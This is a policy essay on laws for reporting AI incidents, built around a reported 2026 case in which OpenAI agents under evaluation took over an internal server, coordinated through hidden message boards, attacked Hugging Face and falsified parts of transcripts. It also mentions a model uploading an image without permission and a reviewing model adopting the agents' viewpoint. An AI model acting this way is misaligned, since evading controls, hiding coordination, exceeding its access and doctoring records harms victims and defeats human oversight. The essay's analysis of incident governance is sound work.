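6. Test safe harbour arrangements, to encourage early and candid reports.
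7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, which is a reason for laws to cover evaluations. Arnold and Llerena expect companies to use the most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. A law that covers only released products would therefore miss the period when developers know least about a model.

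There is good evidence from other fields that near misses are valuable, because they provide many more cases to study than serious harm does. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harm. AISI's incident is an example from AI, in which only a software maintainer's suspicion stopped the malicious code.

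But if near misses are 300 times as common, there will be 300 times as many reports to read. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions will produce so many reports that they "obscure genuinely actionable signals". It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, and it wants agencies to expand their response staff alongside the reporting duty, in line with the number of reports they expect. Companies also interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

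The Forum's members stand to benefit from a narrow law, but Wei and Heim, who have no such interest, also warn against setting thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the agency. Most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary, although Wei and Heim think mandatory ones are possible. They describe a consensus among researchers that a company or employee who reports a near miss should not be punished for the incident, since it caused no harm.

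### The dispute in numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on the agency's capacity to sort reports. Suppose a country's AI developers have 20,000 cases in one year, of which 100 cause harm and 19,900 are near misses. Forty of the cases are serious, meaning they reveal a weakness that could one day cause a catastrophe. Ten of these cause harm and thirty are near misses. The agency's staff can properly examine 1,000 reports a year, and they recognise every serious case they examine.

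| Design | Reports received | Reports examined | Serious cases found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm is reportable | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| The same, plus 300 near misses that developers volunteer | 400 | 400 | 16 |
| Everything is reportable, and staff pick reports at random | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Everything is reportable, and software sorts the reports first | 20,000 | 830 | 32 |
| Two tiers | 720 | 720 | 34 |

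The second row assumes that developers voluntarily report six of the thirty serious near misses to the agency. Under the Forum's present agreement, however, only other companies would see those reports.

The Forum's warning holds in the third row, where staff can read one report in twenty and will find about two of the forty serious cases, far fewer than under the narrow law. GovAI's position looks much better in the fourth row, where software catches 80% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, leaving staff about 830 reports to examine. So a broad law can work, but only if the agency has a good way to sort reports before the law takes effect.

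Under the two-tier design, developers report an event individually if it caused harm or if it meets one of a few listed conditions. They record everything else in a log, send the agency regular totals, and hand over the details on request. Reasonable conditions might be that an agent interfered with an outsider's property or work, that it deceived its developer or bypassed its controls, or that only luck or an outsider's alertness prevented harm. In the table, these conditions are assumed to cover 24 of the 30 serious near misses and 596 of the ordinary ones.

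AISI's malicious code and the takeover of OpenAI's internal software server would both go in the upper tier. The takeover began on 26 June and led to a security investigation on 5 July. One of OpenAI's models uploaded an image to a public hosting service without asking, which could probably have gone in the log.

Under this design, developers sort the near misses instead of the agency. They know more about them, but also have more reason to understate how serious they are. If developers put half of those 24 serious near misses in the log, the agency finds 22 serious cases instead of 34. It would then have capacity for 292 more examinations, but if it spent them on random log entries, it would have about a one-in-four chance of finding even one serious case, because there would be only 18 among nearly 19,300 entries. It would do better to search the whole log with software and compare it with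 complaints from outsiders.

CSET supports a similar combination, with mandatory reports for a defined set of incidents, voluntary reports for the rest and an easy channel for the public. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. They would let an agency revise these requirements by regulation, because an event that is surprising this year may be routine and well understood in two years. That seems wise for the upper tier's conditions, which nobody is likely to get right on the first attempt.

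A near miss that the developer has not noticed appears in neither tier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for intrusions by its models. One intrusion had gone undiscovered from January to August. A developer can evidently search hundreds of millions of records when it wants to, so a duty to look for near misses would be demanding but not absurd.

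### Logs and attribution

A report tells an agency that something happened. Finding out why takes an investigation, and the evidence may be gone before one begins.

In the Hugging Face case, an ordinary repair destroyed some of the evidence. On 6 July, after agents had taken over an internal software server, OpenAI replaced it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), this erased every message that agents had left for one another there. Staff had good reason to replace the server quickly, but the messages could have shown how the agents had been coordinating before the attack. A rule requiring a copy before any repair would have added very little work for OpenAI.

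The later records had gaps too. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. An investigator therefore needs at least one set of records that the agents could not reach.

GovAI's recommendation on preserving data should probably extend to the model itself. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted afterwards. METR could not question it or run it again. AISI and Anthropic both restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original runs, and their findings undermined the explanation that the model had simply been confused. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to try this with the model that led the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a sound safety reason to lock that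 model away, but it still exists, and a law could require supervised access for investigators.

Tracing an agent to its operator is harder. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI got in touch, and DseWiki's moderator had to wait for outside researchers and Reuters. An agent's traffic could carry a code, like a vehicle's number plate, that a victim could send to a registry to identify the operator. This would work well for agents that stray by accident. But an agent trying to hide might remove the code, and a criminal would not attach one, so victims would still need investigators to compare their logs with the developers'.

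### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, access to nine of its researchers, and roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

The inquiry was originally planned to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and METR reports that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led to significant revisions. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion.

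Both sides had agreed beforehand on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. Everything else was outside the inquiry, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and how OpenAI had investigated it.

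OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from those days. The table shows what these limits left out.

| Event | Within the dates? | Within the questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team at OpenAI sees agents reaching the internet | No | No |
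| 27 June: on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Yes | No |
| 7 July: OpenAI lets the evaluations restart | Yes | No |
| 11–13 July: agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| 13–19 July: agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems | No | No |
| 20 July onwards: OpenAI investigates and notifies others | No | No |

The limits on the questions METR could address mattered more than the dates its investigation covered, which drew most of the criticism. That period included two of OpenAI's most important decisions, letting the run continue in June and restarting the tests in July. METR could record these decisions but had agreed not to judge them. Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators "did a good job" but hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

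OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains why the company thinks its safeguards failed. It names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. That is better than no check, but OpenAI chose the advisers. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and confirming it was not among the agreed questions.

The investigators' independence was also limited because OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, since OpenAI could also refuse to invite anyone next time. METR partly answers this in the report, stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.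 METR also admits that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. The admission is to METR's credit, and it is also the best argument for giving investigators a legal right of entry.

A less obvious problem was that the investigators left much of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule that out. With more time, the investigators could have had a different company's model check the work.

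METR's inquiry remains the best public account of what the agents did, but it could not cover OpenAI's own conduct. An agency with powers of its own would be better placed to investigate that. GovAI wants independent investigations to be compulsory for serious cases. CSET goes further and proposes a permanent, independent agency to investigate AI incidents.

### Safe harbour and confidentiality

A developer's lawyers are likely to ask what risks an honest report could create for the company. SAFE, the industry's draft scheme, offers no safe harbour against penalties, and the EU promises only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

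Fear of legal trouble affects what people report. In a survey of healthcare workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also cite research which found that firms may deliberately keep fewer records of a security breach if they expect the records to appear in a lawsuit. A reporting law could therefore leave investigators with less evidence than they would have had without it.

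*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that regulation protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit in advance and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Unlike liability protection alone, the deposit would mean that a company could lose money by staying silent.

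Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is mostly voluntary, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet. Requiring all companies to report would remove much of that disadvantage. They also suggest letting companies combine reports, remove names where possible, and file a simple notice at first, with the details due once the emergency is over.

Confidentiality protects a reporter less than immunity does, but it is easier to grant. It can come with limits on how the recipient uses the information. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief allows members to use shared information only for listed purposes such as evaluations, safeguards and safety research. A government could promise similar limits and keep trade secrets out of its published summaries. If it kept everything secret, though, other developers could not learn from the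 reports.

Individual employees need different protection, because their own company may punish them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and disclose serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside that group who notices something strange in a log may have less protection.

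Anonymity only partly protects people who report. Wei and Heim found that workers fear being identified even in anonymous systems, and that fear is reasonable in a team of five engineers. An investigator also can't call an anonymous reporter back to ask which server was involved. A confidential channel, in which one trusted official knows the reporter's name, is probably better for technical reports.

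### The case against immunity

Aviation's immunity protects a pilot who made a mistake, whereas an AI safe harbour would mostly protect companies, some worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company's mistake might be a decision to keep running a dangerous test after several alarms. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine, because they are on board the aircraft. A developer whose agents damage somebody else's systems may bear little of the harm unless a court makes it pay.

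The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the other obligations in a proposed framework for regulating frontier AI. If a company could cancel its liability by reporting an incident, it would have less reason to prevent the incident. Victims would also be worse off. Hugging Face, for example, had to clean up dozens of servers, and might have found it harder to recover the cost if OpenAI had been promised that its report could never be used against it.

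The need for immunity is also weakest where reporting is compulsory, because a company that must report does not need a reward for doing so, and a penalty for silence may work just as well. The data breach laws improved matters by giving companies something to fear. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used legal secrecy, through court orders and confidential settlements, to hide product defects from the public.

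Narrower legal protection would avoid most of these objections. A law could bar courts and regulators from using the report itself but let them use the logs, emails and underlying facts. OpenAI could then admit in its report that staff had ignored an alarm, and Hugging Face could still prove it from the alarm records. The protection could apply only to prompt, complete reports and exclude deliberate concealment and recklessness. It could be more generous for near misses, since there is no victim to compensate.

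This protection would not satisfy every lawyer, because an opponent could use a frank report to work out where to look for evidence. That may be why GovAI recommends testing safe harbours before adopting them generally. A two- or three-year trial covering only near misses would show whether developers report more when they are protected, and the government would give up very little if they don't.

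### Repair plans and shared lessons

GovAI's last recommendation would require developers to plan how to fix a failure after an investigation. Someone would check that they had fixed it, and other developers would hear what they had learned. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. California's rules require even less, since a report need not mention a remedy.

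The METR inquiry gives a rough idea of what the investigations behind such plans would cost. It took three people, six days on site and about $400,000 of computing, plus the time to write 91 pages. Ten such inquiries a year would need about $4 million of computing. That is a lot for a state emergency agency but very little for a company like Anthropic, which had revenue of $17 billion in a quarter, so it would make sense for developers to pay through a fee that does not depend on the findings. Most incidents would be smaller than this one, but an inquiry into a company's decisions as well as its agents would need more interviews and probably more lawyers.

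Repairs can be a greater burden than investigations because they delay other work. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about nine weeks while it rebuilt its controls, and a developer that did the same might release a model later than its competitors. The agency would need engineers who could distinguish a real repair from a plausible description of one, and those engineers could earn far more at the companies they were inspecting.

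A detailed account of how a safeguard failed can also help someone defeat the same safeguard elsewhere. Developers could receive the technical details in confidence while the public gets a summary. The nuclear industry shares reports in similar layers. National systems collect them and pass on to the International Atomic Energy Agency's system only what would be useful in other countries.

OpenAI's restart in July shows why somebody should check a repair even when the plan seems reasonable. The plan was to replace the compromised server and work on the flaw, but by the evening of 8 July, agents in the new tests had set up another message board, which they later used in the attack on Hugging Face.
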